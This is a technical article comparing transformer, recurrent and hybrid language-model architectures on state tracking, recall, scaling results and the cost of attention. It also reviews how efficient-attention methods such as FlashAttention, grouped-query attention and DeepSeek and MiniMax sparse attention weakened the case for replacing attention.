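| Recall, 32 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, 128 bits | 96% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| State-based recall, 32 bits and swaps | 74% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| State-based recall, 128 bits and swaps | 54% | 64% | 100% | 57% |

Guessing would give about 20% on state tracking and 50% on the other two tasks. The hybrid got perfect scores on all three, even on programs with twice as many updates as any in its training. Without negative eigenvalues, it could not handle long series of updates.

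The pattern matches the theory, but the theorems don't explain all of it. They apply to programs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a four-layer transformer tracking four updates, yet the one tested got only half of those right. The Gated DeltaNet model had thousands of numbers in its memory but couldn't reliably recall one of 64 bits. Both failures must come at least partly from what the models learned. Training was also delicate. Merrill and colleagues reported the best of several runs for each model, and for the two tasks with changing variables they inserted lines that revealed some of the intermediate values. The inserted lines follow a method from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), which also identifies cases where linear recurrent models may fail because the code leaves part of the state hidden.

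### How much does this matter in practice?

The limit on transformers applies to a single pass through the network. A transformer that writes out its reasoning gets another pass with each token, so it can do more sequential work by writing more. For example, it can record the arrangement after every swap and read it back before the next one. The extra tokens take time and enlarge the KV cache. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) argues that hybrids need to write less. A pure recurrent model can also write out its steps, but it may be unable to recall them exactly later.

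Depth also helps more than the theorems might suggest. A network can merge swaps in pairs, as Mamba's scan does with its updates, reducing 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. A transformer with dozens of layers could in principle have enough depth for any realistic list of swaps, although it might not learn this method. The result for padded hybrids is further from practice because it allows the number of blank tokens to grow as a power of the text's length. Even growth as the square could mean a million blank tokens for a text of 1,000 tokens.

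A model that can solve more formal problems won't necessarily predict text better. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a possible link, based on an existing theory that language modelling consists of many separate tasks. Some tasks are common and others rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. In this theory, a model learns each task after seeing enough examples of it, and the total loss falls smoothly because there are so many tasks.

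They add the assumption that an architecture can express only some of the tasks. The rest may be impossible to learn fully, or may need more parameters and examples because the model has to approximate them with a large table of memorised cases. The version that best fits their experiments is the simplest, in which inexpressible tasks just need more examples. If ε is the share of such tasks, T and T′ are the numbers of examples that expressible and inexpressible tasks need, and β is now the data exponent of the scaling law, the data coefficient is proportional to

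(1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β

For example, suppose a tenth of tasks are inexpressible and need ten times as many examples. With β at 0.22, the coefficient is 6.6% higher than for a model that can express everything, and the model needs about a third more training tokens to reach the same loss. A more expressive architecture would therefore save a useful amount of data, but because the exponent stays the same, the theory predicts that it would save the same factor at every scale.

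That prediction depends on common and rare tasks being equally likely to be inexpressible. If long chains of updates occur mainly in rare tasks, a more expressive model would gain little in small training runs and more in large ones. Merrill and colleagues warn against relying on the theory's exact numbers, because the theory simplifies learning and doesn't describe what happens inside a network. They also suggest that hybrids may benefit from more stable training.

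Their own experiments provide mixed support. As the theory predicts, hybrids with Gated DeltaNet scaled better than hybrids with Mamba-2, which is confined to TC⁰. But removing the negative eigenvalues, which decided the results of the state-tracking tests, made almost no difference on ordinary text. At about a billion parameters, the hybrids scored 0.669 bits per byte with them and 0.667 without them on a set of benchmarks, where lower is better. The transformer scored 0.682. Gated DeltaNet may have some advantage other than expressiveness, or it may be more expressive without negative eigenvalues than anyone has shown. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear all leave negative eigenvalues out.

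An average over all tokens could also hide a benefit, just as it hid Mamba's trouble with phone books. Ai2, which developed Olmo Hybrid, later compared transformers and hybrids on particular kinds of token and found that hybrids did better on open-class words, such as nouns and verbs. It suggested that state tracking might be the reason.

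## Did the pure challengers' claims hold up in larger tests?

For years before today's challengers appeared, researchers had been proposing improvements to the transformer, many of which did not hold up when retested. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt dozens of published modifications in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mainly small changes or ideas that had come out of the same codebase, so the team suspected that many gains depended on implementation details.

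A year later, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at a range of sizes in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). The ranking changed with scale, so the best architecture at small sizes was not always the best at large ones.

Inventors also tend to know how to tune their own design better than the transformer they compare it with. A challenger's first results therefore need retesting at larger scale, preferably against a transformer tuned with equal care.

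### The original claims

Hyena, RWKV, RetNet, Mamba and xLSTM were each introduced with a claim to match or beat the transformer. Hyena, the only one not yet discussed, mixes tokens with long convolutions, as S4 does, and multiplies the results by gates that it computes from the text.

| Design | Largest model | Training tokens | Transformers used for comparison | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena (2023) | 0.36 billion parameters | 15 billion | GPT-style | Same perplexity with 20% less compute |
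| RWKV-4 (2023) | 14 billion | 330 billion | Pythia and other open models | Equal quality at equal size |
| RetNet (2023) | 6.7 billion | 100 billion | The developers' own | Better quality above about 2 billion parameters |
| Mamba (2023) | 2.8 billion | 300 billion | Pythia and other open models | Equal to transformers twice its size |
| xLSTM (2024) | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | Llama-style | Better quality at equal size |

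These experiments were small. Hoffmann and colleagues had already trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, more than four times as many as any challenger in the table used.

Hyena's claim was the first to weaken. Arora and colleagues found that convolution-based models like Hyena trailed transformers by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, mostly because of poor recall. By 2024, Hyena's lead developer, Michael Poli, was studying hybrids instead.

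RetNet's developers called it a "successor to Transformer" and reported that a 7-billion-parameter version generated text 8.4 times as fast as a transformer at a length of 8,000 tokens. Lahoti and colleagues, whose team includes Mamba's inventors, later wrote that RetNet and some related models "noticeably underperformed Transformers". This is weak evidence, because they work on a competing design and gave no new measurements of RetNet. But their claim is plausible, given RetNet's fixed decay.

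Mamba's claim to match transformers twice its size was the most striking, and it depended heavily on the baseline. Those transformers were older open models such as Pythia, which were trained on the same data but followed a recipe close to GPT-3's. Gu and Dao also compared Mamba with a stronger transformer that used the improvements Llama had made popular. At sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba roughly matched a transformer of this kind with the same number of parameters. Its twofold advantage therefore came largely from the older recipe used for the other transformers.

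### Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter test

Until 2024, controlled comparisons had stopped at about 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) went well beyond both limits. Most of the team worked at Nvidia, but it also included Gu and Dao, so Mamba had expert support.

One larger test compared a transformer, a Mamba, a Mamba-2 and a hybrid, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters. All were trained on the same mixture of 70% English text, 15% text in other languages and 15% code, in passages of 4,096 tokens. One set of runs used 1.1 trillion tokens and another used 3.5 trillion. The original Mamba was used only in the shorter runs because it trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2.

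The table gives average accuracy on five sets of short questions about common sense and school science, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Each MMLU prompt began with five solved examples, and guessing on that exam would score 25%.

| Model | Training tokens | Five short tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.9% | 46.3% |
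| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.1% | 28.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.6% | 29.2% |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.1% | 50.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.6% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 70.7% | 53.6% |

On the short tasks, the pure models matched the transformer in the shorter runs, and Mamba-2 outperformed it in the longer ones. Nothing suggested that the pure models could match a transformer twice their size.

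The large gap on MMLU came mostly from the format of the exam. Normally a model is given four answers labelled A to D and has to predict the right letter. Waleffe and colleagues also left out the list of options and measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. The transformer then scored 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The pure models had stored as much knowledge as the transformer but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter, which requires looking back at the question. With 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 learned to do this almost as well as the transformer.

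More training didn't fix the pure models' trouble with copying. Waleffe and colleagues gave the models the phone-book test that Jelassi and colleagues had used. The transformer found the right number almost every time, up to its full context of 4,096 tokens. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, both pure models began to fail when the phone book was longer than about 500 tokens. After 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 still couldn't reliably find the number in phone books longer than about 1,000 tokens. It often got several digits right, so it had kept an approximate version of the entry. Naming the person before showing the phone book helped, but both pure models still got worse well before 4,096 tokens.

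Mamba-2 was also worse at learning from examples in the prompt. In the longer runs, going from no solved examples to five raised the transformer's MMLU score by 4.4 points and Mamba-2's by 1.5. On RULER, a set of artificial tests that mostly involve finding and combining facts in long texts, Mamba-2 averaged 52% and the transformer 78%. Mamba-2 did well when a text contained a single fact to find, but badly when the text also contained similar facts, scoring 14% on one such test where the transformer scored 94%.

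The transformer was a fair baseline, though perhaps not the strongest one. It had rotary position encoding and the newer SwiGLU function, and Waleffe and colleagues used the same learning rates and batch sizes for every architecture after smaller experiments suggested that similar settings suited them all. But tripling the training data raised the transformer's average on the five short tasks by a surprisingly small 0.3 points. If the shared settings suited it poorly in the longer training run, Mamba-2's lead on those tasks would partly reflect tuning. Tuning couldn't explain the copying results, where the transformer was far ahead.

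### What four attention layers added

The hybrid in the same study had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Waleffe and colleagues chose this mix after trying different proportions in models with 130 million parameters. Loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention layers, and tests at 840 million parameters were consistent with this.

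The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by an average of 2.65 points. On MMLU it trailed until about 1.5 trillion training tokens and then moved ahead, so a shorter comparison would have favored the transformer. On the five short tasks it was no better than pure Mamba-2. The attention layers helped on tasks that required looking something up. The hybrid solved the phone-book test perfectly up to about 5,500 tokens, slightly beyond its training length, and scored 82% on RULER.

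Results were more mixed after further training on longer passages. With texts of 32,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 70% on RULER against the transformer's 56%. On nine long-text benchmarks with more natural tasks, the transformer led by 1.4 points, mainly because the hybrid did worse when it had to combine facts from several documents. Waleffe and colleagues suspected that irrelevant documents confused the recurrent layers. They also found the hybrid more sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, although many of those prompts had been written with transformers in mind.

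Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer on long inputs. Some of that gain came from sharing keys and values among groups of attention heads, which reduced the hybrid's cache by a factor of four. The transformer stored a separate set for each of its 32 heads, but it could have shared them too without Mamba. The hybrid also had 4 attention layers instead of 32, which reduced the cache by another factor of eight. The two models trained at nearly the same speed, since each used about 30% of the chips' theoretical capacity on 1,024 GPUs.

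### Larger open models

Several groups have since released pure challengers that people can download. In 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon Mamba, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 5.8 trillion tokens. Its developers called it the first competitive attention-free model of its size and reported better average benchmark scores than Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. But those transformers were trained on different data, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the architecture contributed.

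xLSTM 7B was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and released in 2025. Its developers made more modest claims, describing its quality as comparable to that of similar-sized models and emphasising its speed.

Peng and colleagues introduced RWKV-7 the same year. In *The End of Transformers?*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) collected published scores for many small models, including 1.5-billion-parameter versions of RWKV-7 and Qwen2.5, a transformer. RWKV-7 led on five of seven benchmarks, by 1 to 7 points. It trailed by 10 points on the harder science questions and by 18 on MMLU (43.3% against 60.9%). This looks a little like Nvidia's results after 1.1 trillion tokens, but the two models also differed in training data, and Fichtl and colleagues warn that published scores aren't standardised.

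One paper found no pure challenger to include in its comparison of models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The paper also covered a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots. In July 2025, none of the top ten models was known to use an alternative to full attention, pure or hybrid, though some developers kept their designs secret.

### The xLSTM scaling study

The strongest recent claim about training efficiency comes from xLSTM's own developers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 292 transformers and 380 pure xLSTM models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. The largest run used 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. At every level of compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer.

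Beck and colleagues counted FLOPs more precisely than the usual 6ND estimate, which ignores the compute needed to compare tokens and so would have hidden the difference between the two designs. Most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens. The team also tried 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and xLSTM did better at both lengths, with a larger advantage at 16,384.

xLSTM seems to have won because it costs less to run, and so can be larger, rather than because it learns more from each token. When Beck and colleagues divided each compute budget as well as possible between model size and data, both architectures fell close to the same line relating size to loss. An xLSTM and a transformer of equal size therefore predicted text about equally well, but the xLSTM needed fewer FLOPs per token. It could spend the savings on more parameters.

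If that explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as models get wider. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, comparing tokens takes about 30% of a transformer's computation when the width is 1,600 and the passage has 8,192 tokens. For the same passage length, it takes about 14% at a width of 4,096 and 4% at 16,384. A recurrent design can save at most that share, and it saves less in practice because its own layers also require computation. To keep the advantage, developers would have to train on longer passages as their models grew.

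The fitted exponents support the same conclusion. At several fixed ratios of training tokens to parameters, Beck and colleagues fitted total loss as λ/C^η, with no separate term for the loss that no model can remove. They emphasised that xLSTM's exponent, like a transformer's, stayed constant even when small models trained on very large amounts of data.

| Tokens per parameter | xLSTM exponent | Transformer exponent | Transformer's lead |
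|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| 44 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| 220 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| 550 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

The transformer's exponent is slightly higher in every row. The differences could easily be noise, since Beck and colleagues gave no margins of error. If they are real, a difference of 0.003 would shrink xLSTM's lead by about 0.7% of the loss with each tenfold increase in compute, so a 2% lead would last about three such increases. xLSTM is therefore more like rival P from the first section, which had a better coefficient, than rival Q, whose advantage grew with scale.

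The transformer baseline was reasonable but not the most modern. It followed Llama 2, from 2023, and its attention heads did not share keys and values. Beck and colleagues adapted the training recipe from xLSTM 7B and used it for both architectures, although they tuned learning rates for selected sizes. As a check, they measured how fast the best transformer size grew with compute and found an exponent of 0.575, close to the 0.571 in an earlier independent study. That study also found that the best results required tuning the learning rate, the batch size and an optimiser setting separately at every model size, which would have required too much compute for Beck and colleagues.

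In its training experiments, the study measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether xLSTM could find an entry in a phone book. The speed tests ran on a single GPU with standard software and one user at a time. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM took 30 to 50% less time to produce the first token than a transformer of the same size. After the first token, the largest xLSTM generated each token faster than the smallest transformer. On short prompts there was little difference.

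Beck and colleagues mention an earlier scaling study by Xuyang Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that several linear-cost designs scaled about as well as transformers, but no better. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different architectures and methods, but xLSTM's lead would be more convincing if a group with no stake in xLSTM had also measured it.

### Mamba-3

Lahoti and colleagues made a similar claim for Mamba-3 in 2026, but with much smaller models. They trained models of four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text in passages of 2,048 tokens. The table shows perplexity on text from the same source. The larger Mamba-3 variant writes four key–value pairs per token, and the team narrowed its feed-forward layers to keep the total parameter count the same.

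| Parameters | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 16.89 | 16.52 | 16.59 | 16.46 |
| 440 million | 13.03 | 13.01 | 12.87 | 12.72 |
| 880 million | 11.42 | 11.37 | 11.23 | 11.11 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.51 | 10.45 | 10.35 | 10.24 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the four-pair version also averaged 57.6% on a set of short question-answering and text-completion tasks, against 55.4% for the transformer.

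When perplexity is converted back to loss, the four-pair version leads the transformer by 0.026 at the smallest size, 0.024 and 0.028 at the middle sizes, and 0.026 at the largest. The lead therefore stayed about the same over an eightfold range of sizes. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a transformer of the largest size could close the gap with very roughly 1.3 times the compute, although the formula's constants were fitted to different text. The four-pair layers also train more slowly, which could cancel much of their compute advantage.

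Lahoti and colleagues trained every architecture with the same procedure, which Dao and Gu had developed for Mamba-2. The transformer had a modern Llama-style layout, but they don't describe tuning it separately. A lead of 0.026 is small enough that better settings for the transformer might remove part of it.

Mamba-3's recall remained poor. On a test that requires pulling facts out of regulatory documents, the standard Mamba-3 scored 23% and the transformer 58%. The gap was much smaller on ordinary trivia questions, where Mamba-3 scored 65% and the transformer 68%. On texts twice as long as those in training, Mamba-3 could often find a hidden fact, while the transformer failed completely. But Lahoti and colleagues attribute the transformer's failure to its rotary position encoding, which developers routinely adjust, with some extra training, before using a model on longer texts.

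Mamba-3's speed advantage was much clearer, and it was measured against a strong baseline. This was Llama 3.2 1B, a transformer that shares keys and values between heads, running on the optimised serving program vLLM. With 128 users at once and prompts and answers of 512 tokens each, the two models took about the same time. At 4,096 tokens each, the transformer took 1.7 times as long as the standard Mamba-3. At 16,384 it took seven times as long, though Lahoti and colleagues estimated this from a run with 16 users because 128 didn't fit in the GPU's memory. Mamba-3 was slower at reading the prompt at every length they tried, but it was also the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

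Even Mamba-3's inventors, Lahoti and colleagues, don't expect it to replace attention altogether. They predict that people will mostly use linear layers in hybrids with attention, because linear layers are weaker at recall.

### How large have pure challengers become?

The usual 6ND rule gives a rough idea of how much compute each of the larger pure models used.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
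|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 14B | 14 billion | 0.33 trillion | 2.8 × 10²² |
| xLSTM 7B | 6.9 billion | 2.3 trillion | 9.5 × 10²² |
| Nvidia's Mamba-2 | 8.2 billion | 3.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Falcon Mamba | 7.3 billion | 5.8 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (transformer) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

RWKV-4 has the most parameters of the four pure models, but Falcon Mamba used the most compute. It still used less than half as much as Chinchilla had two years earlier. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released within weeks of Falcon Mamba, used about 150 times as much compute as Falcon Mamba did. At the growth rate of 4.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a comparable frontier run would be about 30 times larger than Llama's by late 2026. On that extrapolation, frontier runs now use several thousand times as much compute as Falcon Mamba.

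Supporters of these designs can therefore argue that they never had a proper chance. Fichtl and colleagues agree that switching is difficult because the software and hardware for transformers are mature. The original Mamba trained so slowly at 8 billion parameters that Nvidia left it out of the longer runs. Mamba-2 fixed that by making better use of the chips, so engineering effort helped. The pure models also did well for the money spent on them. At 8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 beat the transformer on most short tasks, despite the years of work that had gone into improving transformers. If pure models were tuned as carefully as transformers, they might reach a somewhat lower loss.

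Differences in funding are a less convincing explanation for the failures in recall. In Nvidia's test, the pure models had the same training data and nearly the same number of parameters as the transformer, and their inventors took part in the test. Tripling the training data closed most of the gap on MMLU, but Mamba-2 still couldn't reliably copy from a phone book longer than about 1,000 tokens. A larger memory would help but would also slow the model down.

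Switching from transformers has also started to get cheaper. Fichtl and colleagues point to methods for converting a trained transformer into a recurrent design such as RWKV without retraining it from scratch. But a developer who can afford a large run can also train a hybrid. Nvidia's hybrid kept most of the memory savings and needed only four attention layers to pass the phone-book test, so there is little reason to pay for a pure model at the same scale.

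## How did cheaper attention weaken the case for replacing it?

The pure challengers' main selling point was always efficiency, but attention kept getting more efficient while they were being developed. Transformer developers found ways to move less data, store smaller caches and read fewer tokens, so each new challenger had to beat a more efficient transformer than the previous challenger did.

### Moving less data

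A GPU can often do arithmetic faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs. An Nvidia A100 reads its main memory at 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Each of its 108 processors also has much faster memory beside it, but only 192 kilobytes. Standard attention software computed the whole grid of match scores, wrote it to main memory, read it back for the softmax, and then wrote and read the resulting weights. When a medium-sized GPT-2 reads 64 passages of 1,024 tokens at once, one layer produces about 1.07 billion scores.

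Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) showed in *FlashAttention* that the software never has to store this grid. It splits the keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory and handles them one block at a time. The softmax complicates this because it divides each exponential by the sum over all tokens, including those in blocks the software hasn't reached. The software therefore keeps a running sum and corrects the earlier results as it goes. For example, if the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the first two are in one block, the sum after that block is e² + e¹, or 10.11, and the weights are 73% and 27%. The last score adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum. Multiplying the earlier weights by 10.11/11.11 gives 67% and 24%, with 9% for the last token, exactly the weights that processing all three scores together would give.

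On the GPT-2 example, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a nearly sixfold speedup. Arithmetic rose slightly, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, because the software recomputes the scores during training instead of storing them. The faster version would therefore have looked slightly worse by FLOP count alone.

FlashAttention weakened the case for approximate attention methods, many of which needed fewer FLOPs than standard attention but ran no faster. Dao and colleagues found that their exact method beat every alternative they tested up to 512 tokens, and that some approximations began to win only beyond about 1,000 tokens. However, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention's arithmetic and memory traffic both still scale quadratically, though the traffic has a far smaller constant. Tri Dao co-invented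 Mamba the year after FlashAttention.

### Storing less

FlashAttention also doesn't shrink the KV cache. When a model generates text, the chip has to fetch the cache for every new token, so a large cache slows generation and limits how many users can share a chip.

In the original transformer, every attention head has its own keys and values. Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, keeps separate queries but makes all the heads share one set of keys and values. This greatly shrinks the cache but can reduce quality and make training unstable. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. They converted a trained T5 XXL model by averaging the heads' key and value parameters within each group, then training it for another 5% of its original steps.

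With eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on summarisation, translation and trivia fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. A single shared set was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but scored 46.6. A smaller T5 with ordinary attention took 0.37 seconds and scored 46.0, so the larger model with eight groups was both faster and more accurate.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per token instead of full keys and values. Learned matrices can expand this shared vector into different keys and values for each head.

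Sliding-window attention saves memory and arithmetic. If a layer attends to only the last 4,096 tokens, its cache stops growing once the window is full. On a text of a million tokens, it makes about 4 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. But the layer cannot attend to older tokens. A stack of such layers can in principle pass information back further, one window per layer, but the reach seems to be much shorter in practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rebuilding the window caches of a 40-layer model from a single window of recent tokens, instead of one window per layer, with negligible loss.

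Merrill and colleagues compared the memory that one layer of each type needs for a text of about 32,000 tokens. For example, a grouped-query layer that stores 8 sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, needs 128 mebibytes. The table also includes latent attention, based on the 576 numbers per token that Kimi Linear's attention layers store.

| Layer | Memory (MiB) | Multiple of Gated DeltaNet |
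|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention, 32 sets of keys and values | 512 | 485× |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets | 128 | 121× |
| Latent attention | 36 | 34× |
| Grouped-query attention, 4,096-token window | 16 | 15× |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 | 1× |

Grouped queries cut the cache by three-quarters, but it still took 121 times as much memory as Gated DeltaNet's state, and that ratio grows with context length. At a million tokens, the grouped-query layer needs 4 gibibytes and the latent layer more than 1, while the figures in the last two rows stay the same. A sliding-window layer needs 15 times as much memory as the recurrent layer at any length beyond the window.

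That 15-fold advantage nearly disappears in a complete model, because most designs keep some layers of full attention. Suppose one layer in four uses grouped-query attention over the whole text and the other three use sliding windows. At 32,000 tokens, the four layers need 176 mebibytes. Replacing the window layers with Gated DeltaNet reduces this to 131, or by about a quarter. At a million tokens the reduction is only about 1%, since the full-attention layer accounts for nearly all the memory in both designs. A developer who already uses sliding windows therefore needs a reason other than memory, such as better predictions, to switch to recurrent layers.

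### Reading fewer tokens

Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but reads only a small part of it for each new token. Some versions select that part with a fixed pattern, while learned sparse attention trains the model to select it.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains one such method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. For the current token t, a small network (the indexer) gives every earlier token s a score:

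I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head's query qⱼ and weight wⱼ come from the current token, and the key kₛ comes from the earlier one. The layer picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token text, and runs ordinary softmax attention on those alone. The indexer still scores every token, but this takes little compute because it uses few heads and 8-bit numbers.

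A token is either in the top 2,048 or not, so the indexer can't learn its scores from the usual training signal. DeepSeek instead froze an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where the full-attention layers put their weight. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. The two models got similar ratings from users on a public leaderboard, and the sparse one scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. But the sparse model had been trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss.

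This method reduces arithmetic and cache reads but leaves the cache the same size, because the model can't predict which tokens it will need later. Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, tested whether a model could delete the tokens it ignores. Each query put most of its weight on a small share of the text, but different queries used different tokens, and over many queries they used a large part of the cache. A recurrent layer has the same problem because it must select what to keep before later queries arrive.

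DeepSeek's next generation therefore compressed the cache as well. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one type of layer merges every few tokens into a single entry and then reads only selected entries. Another type merges far more tokens into each entry and reads every entry. Both also read a window of recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed. Its cache is about 2% of the size of a common grouped-query design's cache. Merging tokens loses some detail, so V4 loses part of the exact lookup that distinguished attention from recurrence, although its memory still grows with the text.

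V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, shrinks the cache further by letting layers share caches and storing most of the cache in 4-bit numbers. Apart from the small window caches, it stores 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model, so a million-token text takes about 0.9 gigabytes instead of roughly 390. At 32,000 tokens, the entire model's cache is about 28 mebibytes, as much as 26 of Olmo Hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers store. If anything, this comparison favors the recurrent layers, because Olmo Hybrid is a far smaller model.

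Computation has become almost as flat. By DeepSeek's count, which gives less weight to low-precision operations, the work per generated token in V4.1-Flash rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. A recurrent model would avoid that increase, but this would save only a fifth of the work at a million tokens.

### A matched test of sparse attention

DeepSeek converted V3.2 from a model with full attention. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) also trained a sparse model from scratch and compared it with a matching transformer. MiniMax, a Chinese company that had earlier built hybrids with linear attention, uses a simpler selection method than DeepSeek's. For each group of heads, its indexer separately picks 16 blocks of 128 consecutive tokens, which a GPU can fetch more efficiently than scattered tokens.

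Both models had 109 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active, and both trained on 3 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, each used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, similar to the training compute of the larger pure challengers. Their loss curves were almost identical. On MMLU, the sparse model scored 67.2% and the full-attention model 67.0%. On RULER at 32,000 tokens, the scores were 77.5% and 75.0%. The sparse model was about a point behind on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

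Lai and colleagues also converted a trained full-attention model and trained it further on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, it matched full attention on RULER (72.1% against 72.0%) and scored slightly lower on HELMET, another long-text benchmark (45.9% against 46.5%). MiniMax then used the method in a much larger model, M3. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), 57 of M3's 60 layers are sparse.

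In theory, the method's attention needs 28.4 times less arithmetic than grouped-query attention at a million tokens. The measured speedups on Nvidia H800 chips were smaller, at 14.2× for reading a prompt and 7.6× for generating text, because selecting and gathering the blocks also takes time.

These results also weaken the argument that rival architectures take less compute to train. xLSTM's advantage in training compute came from avoiding comparisons between tokens, and on long passages a sparse transformer also avoids most of the compute-intensive comparisons.

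### The cost of choosing

An indexer that scores every earlier token for every new one is itself quadratic. Lai and colleagues give the arithmetic for a text of N tokens. With their model's dimensions, and index keys of 128 numbers, it comes to:

- Full attention: 16,384 N²
- Sparse attention: 512 N² for the indexer, plus 67.1 million × N for reading the selected blocks

The indexer uses 1/32 as much compute as full attention, but its compute also grows with the square of the text's length, so it takes up a growing share of the total as texts get longer.

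| Text length (tokens) | Saving over full attention | Indexer's share of sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 6.4× | 20% |
| 131,072 | 16× | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4× | 89% |
| No limit | 32× | 100% |

At a million tokens, the method is close to its maximum saving of 32×. Beyond that, it is effectively quadratic attention with a smaller coefficient, while a recurrent layer's advantage keeps growing.

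Measurements on deployed models show the same problem. *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) reports that selection takes more than half the time needed to read a million-token prompt. *ADIndex* (2026) treats generation separately, because there the indexer's work for each new token grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Generation can still become slow when the text is long.

Several developers have reduced the indexer's computation without changing how it scales. *IndexCache*, from March 2026, lets neighbouring layers share one selection. In the second half of V4.1-Flash, one layer still scans the whole text, but it chooses, for example, 16,384 candidate positions, and later indexers search only those. Park and Hwu group similar index keys into clusters so that a query can skip irrelevant clusters. This made reading a million-token prompt 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

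In October 2026, Lufkin and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra proposed a method that could remove the quadratic term altogether. It arranges the cache as a tree, using a short calculation to summarise each group of neighbouring keys as one or more new keys, then repeating this on the summaries. With groups of four and six levels, each top-level entry covers 4,096 tokens, so a million-token text has 256 of them. For each query, the method scores these entries, keeps the smallest set expected to contain a chosen share p of the attention weight, and opens only those branches. It repeats this at each level down to individual tokens. Longer texts get deeper trees, so the number of comparisons can grow more slowly than the number of tokens.

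The accuracy results were measured on texts of up to about 256,000 tokens. Lufkin and colleagues added the tree to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained only the part that makes the summaries, on a billion tokens. With a six-level tree, the model did about as well on reasoning and coding as it did with full attention. On RULER it scored 93.3%, compared with 96.0% for full attention, while reading 1 to 6% of the cache. A second model, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, lost more accuracy on retrieval, possibly because its attention layers don't mark token positions.

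Lufkin and colleagues released no optimised GPU software and projected the speedups from a model of the hardware. They estimate that their method would become faster than full attention at about 48,000 tokens and faster than MiniMax's method at about 480,000. At a billion tokens, it would be 373 to 417 times as fast as full attention.

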